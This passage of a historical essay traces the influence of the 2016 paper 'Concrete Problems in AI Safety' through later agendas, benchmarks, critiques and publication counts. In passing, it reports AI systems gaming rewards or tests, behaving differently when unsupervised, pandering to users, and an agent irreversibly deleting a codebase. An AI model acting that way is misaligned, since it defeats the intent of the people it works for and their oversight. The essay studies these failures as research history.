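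Its scope is much wider than the agenda's. Russell and colleagues asked which jobs AI would automate, who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. They divided the technical work on making AI robust into four areas: verification (checking whether a system meets its formal requirements), validity (checking whether a system that meets them could still behave badly), security (keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system) and control (making sure people can still correct it once it is running).

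Two of the agenda's problems are already there in a more abstract form. A proof that an AI system is safe usually has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

Russell and colleagues pointed out that a system can still do harm even if such a proof is correct. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, much as a speech recogniser's designers might wrongly assume that rooms will be quiet. This is close to distributional shift. The requirement ψ may also be the wrong one. Their example, from a textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which also uses a cleaning robot as an example, would call this reward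 hacking.

Scalable oversight fits this scheme less well. In the agenda, the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, so the robot could lack guidance even if φ and ψ were both correct. Russell and colleagues came closest to this problem in their discussion of control, where they briefly suggested research on "applying human judgment efficiently to the highest-value decisions".

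The two groups also expected different kinds of solution. Russell and colleagues put verification first and cited an operating-system kernel that engineers had checked mathematically against its specification. Amodei and colleagues praised similar work on aircraft collision avoidance, but they thought formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning and wanted problems that researchers could study by experiment.

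### Steinhardt's essay and MIRI's agenda

The Future of Life Institute issued a longer survey of research questions with the letter. It covered long-term worries in more detail, including how to limit an AI's impact on the world.

Jacob Steinhardt published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* on his blog in June 2015, a year before he co-wrote the agenda. He argued that AI needs as much safety engineering as a bridge does, even in the short term, and that in the long term it probably needs further precautions. He was also concerned that the usual guarantees in machine learning hold only if the data in use resemble the training data. The agenda contains the same concern, in a passage on giving machine-learning systems a clear "contract" like those that programmers write for software. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that Steinhardt's essay and Christiano's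 writing on AI control had inspired parts of their paper.

The closest rival list came slightly later, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor and three colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in July 2016. Four of its eight problems resemble problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. These are how to measure and penalise an agent's impact, how a person could oversee a system more capable than themselves, how a classifier could detect that its training data do not settle the right answer, and how to give an agent goals about the world instead of about its own sensors. An agent whose goals concern only its sensors has an incentive to tamper with them, which is a form of reward hacking.

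| Document | Which of the five problems it contains | How fully |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter (January 2015) | None by name | A general call for research |
| Russell and colleagues | Reward hacking, distributional shift, scalable oversight; side effects only as unwanted "consequences" | An example, a logical condition and a passing remark |
| Longer survey (2015) | Side effects, as limits on an AI's impact | A long-term research question |
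| Steinhardt (2015) | Distributional shift; wrong objectives in general | An argument, without a programme of experiments |
| Taylor and colleagues (July 2016) | Side effects, scalable oversight, part of distributional shift, part of reward hacking | A theoretical discussion of each |
| Amodei and colleagues | All five | Definitions, earlier work, approaches and suggested experiments |

MIRI had announced its new programme in May 2016, before the agenda came out, so it would have published a list like this anyway. However, the two lists weren't independent, since Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor for discussions. MIRI was also writing for different readers. Its questions were about future systems much more capable than any that existed, and most were theoretical, so a machine-learning researcher with limited time and hardware would have found less to work on.

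Safe exploration was the best studied of the five problems, but it has no heading of its own in Russell and colleagues' priorities or among MIRI's eight problems. Before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the connection, people who wrote lists of safety problems had apparently not linked safe exploration to their subject, even though García and Fernández's survey of the field was in print by the end of 2015.

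### What Amodei wanted from the paper

Amodei explained the purpose of the list in the interview Conn published in August 2016. He had first noticed the problem as an engineer, when a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings of Americans without strong accents did very well on similar recordings and terribly on noisy ones or other accents. At Google, he had seen the company's photo service label Black people as gorillas. Its classifier had no information about why that mistake was far worse than most others.

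When he searched the machine-learning literature for work on such failures, he found a fair amount, scattered across largely unrelated areas. Much of it concerned particular applications, and a lot of it predated recent progress with neural networks. He wanted to review this work and propose an agenda for bringing it up to date. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines smarter than people. He found them thought-provoking but preferred to work on systems that existed or that somebody might build within a few years. He called the area between these two literatures a "middle space".

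There was a social reason to want such a space. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues but then brought up control, transparency and bias in their own work. Andrew Ng, a well-known researcher at Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Someone who agreed with Ng could still work on preventing a robot from breaking vases.

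Amodei's description of the literature is believable because the paper cites about 170 works, including some on econometrics, robotics, computer security and advertising, whose authors had little reason to read each other. But he was describing his aims two months after publication, and could not yet know whether the list had connected anyone. Steinhardt had also tried to address both kinds of concern in 2015, and Russell and colleagues had put short-term and long-term research in one document. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" added a short list of experiments from authors who mostly worked at leading laboratories.

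### AI Safety Gridworlds

DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues released in November 2017, was the first major attempt to turn a list like this into a set of tests. An agent moves around a small grid and earns a visible reward, while a hidden performance function scores how well it does what the designers want.

The environments cover eight problems in two groups. In the first group, the reward and the performance function differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while behaving badly. These environments test for side effects and for reward hacking, which Leike and colleagues called reward gaming. They also test whether an agent lets people interrupt it, and whether it behaves the same when its supervisor is away. In the supervisor test, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if the supervisor is there, but the designers want it never to take the shortcut.

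In the second group the two functions are the same, and the challenge is to keep performing well in difficult conditions. One environment tests safe exploration by requiring an agent to learn to cross an island without ever stepping into the water. Another tests the response to distributional shift by training an agent beside a lake of lava and then placing it beside a slightly different one. In a third, a friend or an enemy may have chosen where to put the reward. In the last, the agent can drink whisky that makes its later moves random.

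Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. Both were almost certain to fail on the first group, because they maximise the visible reward and those problems test behaviour that the reward leaves out. The failures on the second group are more informative, since an agent that generalised well could have succeeded there.

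Four of the agenda's five problems appear in this set. The fifth, scalable oversight, has no direct test, because the supervisor environment tests whether an agent behaves well when unwatched, not how well it can learn from scarce feedback. The other additions came partly from DeepMind's research, such as Orseau's work on interruptible agents. Three of the researchers had commented on the agenda before it was published, so the overlap may come from conversations as much as from the paper.

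### The 2021 revision

Steinhardt and Schulman, who co-wrote the agenda, also co-wrote its successor with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) offers "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". The four name Russell and colleagues' priorities as an early work that identified safety problems, and credit the agenda with making several of those problems more concrete.

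The revised list has four headings. Robustness covers withstanding rare events and attackers. Monitoring covers detecting hazards, including a model's hidden abilities. Alignment covers giving systems the right objectives, and systemic safety covers the wider setting, such as the security of the computers that run the models.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept none of the five original headings unchanged. Reward hacking became "proxy gaming" and side effects became "unintended consequences", both under alignment. They in effect split distributional shift in two, putting performance on new data under robustness and detection of failures under monitoring. They gave no heading to safe exploration or scalable oversight, although they asked for ways to check statements that people can't verify in a reasonable time.

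Later agendas also covered subjects that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had deliberately set aside. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed deliberate attacks, misuse and transparency as related problems outside the paper's scope, even though one of them, Olah, was already known for visualising neural networks. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues devoted half of their robustness section to attacks and asked for tools to inspect models for hidden behaviour. Between the two papers, the release of GPT-3 had shown that a language model could acquire abilities, such as arithmetic, without being explicitly trained for them.

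### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) presents the result in four parts, on risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience.

This structure resembles the 2015 priorities more than the 2016 agenda. The part on development moves from specification and validation to design and then to verification. It defines validation and verification by the same two questions Russell and colleagues had used, "did I build the right system?" and "did I build the system right?". Engineers have long used such questions, so the wording alone is weak evidence that it came from the 2015 priorities. But Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee, and both documents quote the same sentence from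 Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on why society needs agents to be safe.

Two of the agenda's names are still headings within that structure. Casper and Mindermann discuss "reward hacking" under specification, with examples such as a chatbot that learns to pander to its users' opinions. They also report that models finding loopholes in tests are now a leading concern for test designers. "Scalable oversight" is a heading under control, where it means having less capable systems supervise more capable ones. This meaning is closer to Christiano's sense of "scalable" than to the agenda's.

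The document mentions side effects only as something that a good specification should avoid. One of its examples is an AI agent that irreversibly deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, which its user had not expected. This case would have suited the agenda well, but Casper and Mindermann discuss it under "sandboxing" (limiting what an agent can affect) and do not propose a penalty for impact. Neither safe exploration nor distributional shift has its own section, although the part on testing covers unfamiliar situations. The document is about general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, for which safe exploration matters most.

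Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 academic papers and sorted them into eight types of risk, building on a scheme from DeepMind. Unsafe exploration is one type, and changing data distributions are another. Reward hacking is not a separate type, but they mention wireheading, a form of it, under two of the eight.

| 2016 heading | Leike and colleagues (2017) | Hendrycks and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Casper and Mindermann |
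|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Kept | Renamed, under alignment | No separate type | Merged into specification |
| Reward hacking | Renamed | Renamed, under alignment | Spread over several types | Kept, under specification |
| Scalable oversight | No direct test | Dropped as a heading | Human feedback comes under "lack of control enforcement" | Kept, with another meaning |
| Safe exploration | Kept | Dropped as a heading | Kept | No section |
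| Distributional shift | Kept | Split between robustness and monitoring | Kept, as changing distributions | No section |

The two problems that had large literatures before 2016 are still categories in the academic review, and very likely would be even without the agenda. "Reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" are the names that lasted in a document about current general-purpose models. Neither problem had an established research field in 2016, so the agenda could more easily influence what people called it.

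### Old work under a new label

One objection is that the agenda attached the words "AI safety" to research that was already under way. This is largely true of safe exploration and distributional shift, and Amodei and colleagues were open about how much earlier work they were reviewing. It is much less true of side effects, on which there was very little earlier research.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows how broadly the label can be applied. They searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then removed those without a clear safety motivation. Their largest category is noise and outliers, which includes research on classifiers that cope with wrongly labelled data. Their representative works include domain-adversarial networks, a method from 2014, and the formulation of adversarial training that Mądry and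 colleagues proposed without citing the agenda. Statisticians and engineers would have studied noisy data even if nobody had called it safety research.

Relabelling is harmless if everyone knows it has happened, but it misleads anyone who assumes that more papers under the new label means more work on the problem. It can also hide older results. A student who searched for "reward hacking" in 2017 would not have found the bicycle that rode in circles or the theorem about reward shaping that explained it, and reading the agenda would not have led the student to either.

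The opposite risk is that a safety label makes ordinary work on better AI look more valuable than it is. Casper and Mindermann call this "safetywashing" and raise it about scalable oversight. They write that the ability to supervise very capable systems has uses beyond safety, since developers could use it to build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had presented the overlap between safety and general AI research as an advantage, because they expected semi-supervised RL to be useful for RL in general.

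### Crashes, films and cancer drugs

Raji and Dobbe (2024) made a different complaint in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a short workshop paper. They matched three of the agenda's problems to real incidents and asked whether the agenda's vocabulary explained what had gone wrong.

For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Both companies were using cars on public roads to collect data to improve their driving software, so Raji and Dobbe regarded the driving as a form of exploration.

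American accident investigators emphasised how people had used and supervised the systems, rather than the technical errors. Uber's test driver had been looking at a phone. Managers could review how their drivers behaved but rarely did, and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the system at any time, but had come to rely on it too much and did not understand its limits. In both cases people failed to use an existing safety mechanism, and making the software explore more cautiously would not have fixed that.

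Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released customers' viewing records for the contest, researchers showed that they could identify people in the data, and a lawsuit led the company to cancel a second contest. Raji and Dobbe argue that this harm was not an accident in the agenda's sense, because a company may know that its product harms others and go ahead unless the law stops it. They also describe harms from building AI that no penalty in an agent's reward function would affect, such as the poorly paid work of labeling disturbing images and the energy used in training.

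For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer-treatment adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center developed with IBM's Watson, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patients' records, so it learned from medical guidelines and journal articles, which were a poor substitute. Watson also adapted badly to new evidence. In 2018 American regulators approved a cancer drug on the basis of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe suggest that such failures are why the project closed, but the article they cite for its closure dates from 2017, before the drug was approved, so the drug can't have been a reason.

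Raji and Dobbe's examples don't always fit the headings. Uber's car failed to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual place, which looks at least as much like distributional shift, one of the two problems they left out, as the problem they filed it under. They also chose only a handful of incidents, which can't show how often the vocabulary fails. Amodei and colleagues had expressly limited their paper to accidents from poor design, and listed privacy and fairness as separate problems that deserved work.

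Still, the crashes count against the agenda by its own standards. They were accidents, the systems relied on machine learning, and the agenda would have directed researchers to the learning algorithm when the more useful remedy was to require somebody to watch the drivers. Later lists have moved towards Raji and Dobbe's position. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the shortcuts Boeing took on the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor, before two crashes killed 346 people. Casper and Mindermann write that most safety failures stem partly from how organisations manage risk, and give this subject its own section.

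### The value of a shared name

A shared name makes a problem easier to find. If six groups each use a different term for the same failure, a researcher has to discover six terms to read all their work, and 15 pairs of groups could miss each other's work. If everyone adopts one term, a single search is enough. But if a new term is introduced and nobody gives up their old one, there are seven terms and 21 pairs. For several years "reward hacking" was roughly such an extra term, used alongside "reward gaming", "reward corruption" and "specification gaming", and it saved people effort only once it had become common.

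A list also makes it easier to start working on a problem, because it can supply a definition, a few references and a first experiment. The best examples of work that used the agenda this way are Krakovna's on side effects and Hendrycks and Gimpel's on overconfidence. Even Raji and Dobbe benefited from it. They chose the agenda because people often cited it, and its definitions were specific enough to compare with an accident report.

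Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saved. Some of the saving also has a drawback, because researchers who choose problems from a list are less likely to work on what it omits. Newcomers in 2017 who took the agenda as a guide to the whole field would have found only one line on misuse and one on understanding what happens inside a network, both in its list of related problems.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reply to the objection about relabelling by arguing that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work engineers have long done on aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. In their view, making a classifier robust to noise is reliability engineering, and keeping an RL agent within constraints is a branch of control theory. If they are right, safe exploration and distributional shift were already safety problems, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only pointed this out.

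Their method made that conclusion more likely. They relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers, which favours established engineering topics, and left out the online forums where people discuss more speculative risks. The 11 starting points for their citation search also included the agenda and Russell and colleagues' priorities, but this matters less, since only 117 of their 2,783 candidate papers came from that search.

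The continuity they describe also makes the agenda look less necessary. Aviation acquired safety engineers because aircraft crashed, and machine learning would probably have acquired them for similar reasons and borrowed vocabulary from control theory and reliability engineering. Those fields already had terms for constraints, faults and tolerances, but no obvious term for a machine that finds a way to score well at the wrong task.

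## People, money and publication counts after 2016

Even if researchers would have studied all five problems anyway, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could have changed the field by persuading new people to join and donors to fund their work. AI safety grew enormously in the following decade, but several other events drew people and money to it around the time the paper appeared, and most of the growth in published research came much later.

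### Endorsement by Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI announced the paper on their websites at a time when many AI researchers dismissed long-term concerns. OpenAI acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet, and hoped the paper would inspire more people to try, at OpenAI or elsewhere. Olah, writing for Google, called most earlier discussion of AI safety hypothetical and speculative. He described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

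These endorsements are weaker evidence of the profession's reaction than they seem. Christiano wrote OpenAI's announcement with Greg Brockman, the laboratory's chief technology officer, and Olah wrote Google's, so each was promoting a paper he had co-written. Still, both companies were willing to endorse it publicly. In August 2016 Conn called the paper well received when she introduced an interview with Amodei, but she worked for the Future of Life Institute, so she was a sympathetic reader too. Amodei told the interviewer, Seth Baum, that a blogger (he thought Cory Doctorow) had compared the paper's problems to those of child psychology.

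### "Almost a kind of political project"

In December 2024 Anthropic published *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation in which its co-founders, including Amodei and Olah, spoke candidly about the aims of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei joked that he had started the paper to put off another project, which he had since forgotten.

Another speaker, evidently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people didn't take safety seriously, so the authors wanted to list problems that others would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to have credible co-authors from several institutions. He spoke to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. Looking back, he thought the list "hasn't held up that well" because these were not really the right problems, but he considered the paper an important exercise in building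 consensus.

Authors seldom criticise their own best-known work, so the criticism of the list is credible. The claim about consensus is less secure. Both announcements from 2016 emphasised collaboration between institutions, which supports the claim that consensus was the aim, but they don't show that anybody changed their mind. Some of the persuasion also took place before June 2016. Those 20 researchers would have heard the case for safety even if the paper had never been published, so any effect on them came from the authors and not from the publication.

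Other parts of the conversation suggest that attitudes changed slowly. One co-founder who came from physics thought the "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapsed after failed promises, had left AI researchers afraid of ambitious ideas. People have to believe powerful AI can be built before they will worry about it. Another co-founder recalled that in 2014 there were things nobody in the field could say, and thought this mentality lasted until about 2022. If that is right, the 2016 agenda did not end it, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, more likely did.

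### What else was drawing attention to AI safety

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds its conference and publishes its open letter |
| July 2015 | The institute awards about $7 million to 37 research projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI |
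| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell launches the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million |

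Five of the other seven events happened before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. One of the 2015 grants helped to produce the paper by supporting Christiano's work on it.

The two later events don't look much like effects of "Concrete Problems" either. Russell had already helped to write a list of research priorities in 2015, and a university can't usually plan and finance a new centre in two months. Open Philanthropy had already contributed to the 2015 grants. Its grant to OpenAI might have been made partly because Amodei and Christiano worked there, which gave a donor worried about AI risk more reason to support the laboratory. But both men would have been interested in safety without the paper, and donors could have learned that by talking to them.

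### The first recruits

OpenAI had hoped to inspire more people to work on AI safety, but a year after the agenda its own safety team had only two members. Amodei said in a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), that the team consisted of himself and Christiano, both of whom had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He said that a third person would start within weeks and that the laboratory had about 55 staff.

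The interview was partly an attempt to change this. Wiblin worked for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, and his page recommended the agenda and invited listeners to contact OpenAI about jobs. Amodei thought a doctorate in machine learning was the most natural way in, and that people could test whether the work suited them by trying to reproduce models from recent papers quickly. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blog post from the same month, he said that the most valuable safety research also helped with present problems, and that people could do it like any other machine-learning research.

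A student who had thought of AI safety as a branch of philosophy could have learned otherwise from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Any such effect would take time to appear in publications, because a student who began a doctorate in 2017 would typically finish around 2022.

Anthropic's co-founders gave other reasons for their own choices. One, evidently Jack Clark, had written a story about the agenda as a journalist before he joined OpenAI in 2016. But he had been plotting progress in image recognition since 2014, and he was convinced by reading many technical papers, including Amodei's earlier ones on speech. Another speaker, evidently Amodei's sister Daniela, was drawn by OpenAI's non-profit mission and the people she knew there. She had introduced her brother to Brockman, who was then starting the laboratory. Amodei joined in July 2016, only weeks after the paper came out, but given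 that introduction he probably didn't need the paper to join OpenAI.

A third co-founder fits the agenda's intended audience better. This person had worked at startups, wanted to help with AI safety in 2016 and was not strong in mathematics. Some advisers said that safety research required great skill in decision theory, and others that very powerful AI did not seem likely. OpenAI's staff said that an engineer could help, which was enough encouragement. The agenda offered much the same encouragement to people who could not simply message somebody at OpenAI. Most of the co-founders already knew Amodei, so they are a poor sample of such people.

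### Papers published up to 2019

Publication counts cover far more people than a few recollections. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for work published between 1985 and 2019 on 11 topics, including reward hacking, safe exploration, fairness and AI ethics. They adjusted their search terms until about 90 percent of the results in one database were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015.

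That date makes it harder to credit the agenda with the increase, because researchers had finished all the 2015 papers and many of the 2016 papers before it appeared. The agenda could have made the later rise steeper. But the largest source of growth was research on interpretability, which tries to explain why a model gives the answers it does, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not include that subject among its five problems. Juric and colleagues described reward hacking, distributional shift and safe exploration as only emerging, although safe exploration was already growing strongly from a small base.

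The count by Juric and colleagues also includes much ordinary engineering. The journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Authors used "decision trees" as a keyword 1,017 times and "fuzzy systems" 929 times, and neither technique has much to do with the agenda. The count also misses many of the agenda's most likely readers. Juric and colleagues noted that safety researchers often published in blogs or as preprints, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its work private.

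### From 34 papers a year to 1,282

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They then used a related model to recheck the likely safety and ethics papers, and kept those for which safety or ethics was a main goal. Safety here means research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

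| Year | All accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

AI research as a whole was growing quickly too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, an average of about 4,300 a year. The ten conferences in the table, a slightly different set, accepted nearly five times that many papers in 2025.

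This general growth explains little of the rise in safety research. Between 2020 and 2025, the total number of papers in the table grew by a factor of 2.9, and the number of safety papers by a factor of 38. If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025. General growth therefore accounts for only 65 of the 1,248 additional safety papers. The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers grew by a factor of 3.6 and the total grew by 35 percent.

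Language models make mistakes when they sort papers. When a model from another developer repeated the second stage on a sample, its decisions about which papers to keep matched the original model's 85 percent of the time, though many of those matches could have been due to chance. A person checked 34 of the disagreements and agreed with the original model in 29. Errors of this size would change the individual figures but are very unlikely to explain a 38-fold rise.

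The definition of safety matters more. Silva and Oduro put the robustness of image classifiers under reliability and much of the research on cautious RL under general machine learning, so their count leaves out a large part of what the 2016 agenda covered. Another study, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that it classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage classified only 27 percent the same way. Silva and Oduro's figures therefore show when research on the safety of advanced models began to grow rapidly, but research on the agenda's five problems may have grown differently.

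Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its title or abstract, partly because the definitions usually place research on social bias under ethics. The agenda had similarly treated fairness as a separate problem.

### Can a 2016 paper explain growth in 2024?

In 2020, four years after the agenda, the eight conferences in Silva and Oduro's sample that met that year accepted only 34 safety papers between them. If the agenda had strongly stimulated research, its effect should have been easier to see by then. The release of ChatGPT fits the timing much better. Conferences take several months to review submissions, so researchers wrote many of the 2024 papers in the year after the release.

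The papers' subjects support the same conclusion. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of safety papers about attacking, defending, constraining or testing models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Silva and Oduro link this change to the spread of chat models, which researchers could attack and defend. Over the whole period, interpretability was the largest single topic, with 761 papers. Scalable oversight had 113, and was the only one of the agenda's five problems with its own category in their scheme.

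The usual reply is that this expansion needed people and ideas already in place. A professor who has worked on safety for five years can supervise students, and newcomers can start faster if somebody has already defined the problems. On this view, an early start can have a large effect that appears only later.

The agenda's effect on the field's later size depends on why new researchers join. Suppose it brought in ten additional researchers in 2017. If the field grows because its members recruit others, and it doubles every two years, those ten would have become 160 by 2025. If people join because ChatGPT has made the subject important, the agenda would have added only the original ten.

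From 2020 to 2023, the number of safety papers grew by about 68 percent a year. At that rate, there would have been about 450 in 2025, but there were 1,282, so roughly two-thirds of that year's papers were above the earlier trend. By this rough test, steady recruitment by existing researchers doesn't explain such a sudden jump.

The jump also didn't require many specialists. The ten conferences accepted 420 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, an increase equal to about 3 percent of the other papers they accepted in 2024. Researchers already working on language models could have written that many by changing topic. They still needed methods and terms, but by 2023 they could take these from RLHF or from published attacks on chatbots, without going back to "Concrete Problems."

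In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said that some existing models had properties that people feared in future systems, and that this had perhaps not been true five years earlier. If so, the low counts before 2020 partly reflect a lack of suitable systems to study. It would be unfair to blame the agenda for that, but anyone it recruited in 2016 had less to work with.

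### What a delay would have cost

The results below use the yearly counts only to illustrate how much a delay would matter. The first scenario assumes that without the agenda every paper would have appeared 6, 12 or 24 months later. With a 12-month delay, for example, the field would have produced only 900 papers by the end of 2025, which was its actual total a year earlier, and 1,282 fewer than it really produced.

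If ChatGPT instead determined when the later growth began, only the papers up to 2023 would have been late, not those from 2024 and 2025. The last column of the table also assumes that nobody made up for the missing early papers.

| Delay | Papers missing at the end of 2025 if the whole curve moves | Papers missing if only the work up to 2023 is late |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 641 (29%) | 80 (4%) |
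| 12 months | 1,282 (59%) | 160 (7%) |
| 24 months | 1,862 (85%) | 223 (10%) |

The percentages are shares of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. The calculation spreads each year's papers evenly over the year and divides the 126 papers from 2021 and 2022 equally.

The same 12-month delay thus removes either 59 or 7 percent of the papers, depending on what caused the later growth. The subjects and timing of the papers support the last column, at least for the agenda. Even that column probably overstates the agenda's effect, because the agenda was only one of several influences before 2020 and there is no evidence that the whole field would have waited a year for it.

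The first column also shows that the rule of thumb for a delay works badly here. The rule multiplies the delay by the final stock of papers, which gives 2,182 paper-years for a one-year delay. Adding up the shortfall over time gives only about 1,540, because the stock more than doubled during 2025.

### Where the authors went

At least five of the six authors went on to prominent positions in AI. Amodei led safety research at OpenAI and then helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and Olah were among those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in early 2021. Christiano left OpenAI that year to start the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and joined the startup Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

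Some of them used these positions to influence where money and effort went. Olah's *Interpretability*, part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for research proposals, described the work the funder wanted on "reverse engineering" trained networks so that auditors could find unexpected safety problems. Amodei said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that other companies set up interpretability teams after Anthropic did. He thought some were inspired by its work and others were afraid of looking less responsible. However, Olah was interested in interpretability before the agenda was written.

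In late 2022, Amodei and Christiano also began to discuss limits on developing dangerous models. Their first idea was to stop making models larger at a certain point until researchers had solved particular safety problems. They replaced this with a series of thresholds, each requiring tests and stronger precautions. Christiano worked out the design separately because they expected other companies to accept it more readily from a third party. Anthropic announced its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, within a month or two of his. Like the 2016 paper, this approach relied on credible people outside one company, but it dealt with risks that the paper's agenda had barely discussed.

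These careers make the paper look more important in retrospect, but they do not show that publishing it gave the authors their lasting influence. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the agenda was among the safety projects on which Anthropic's founders had worked together, but she said the team was known for GPT-3, for research on how models improve with size, and for Olah's work on visualising networks. The paper may have helped Steinhardt more, since he was still a doctoral student in 2016. Schulman probably needed it least, because he had already co-founded OpenAI and developed trust region policy optimization.
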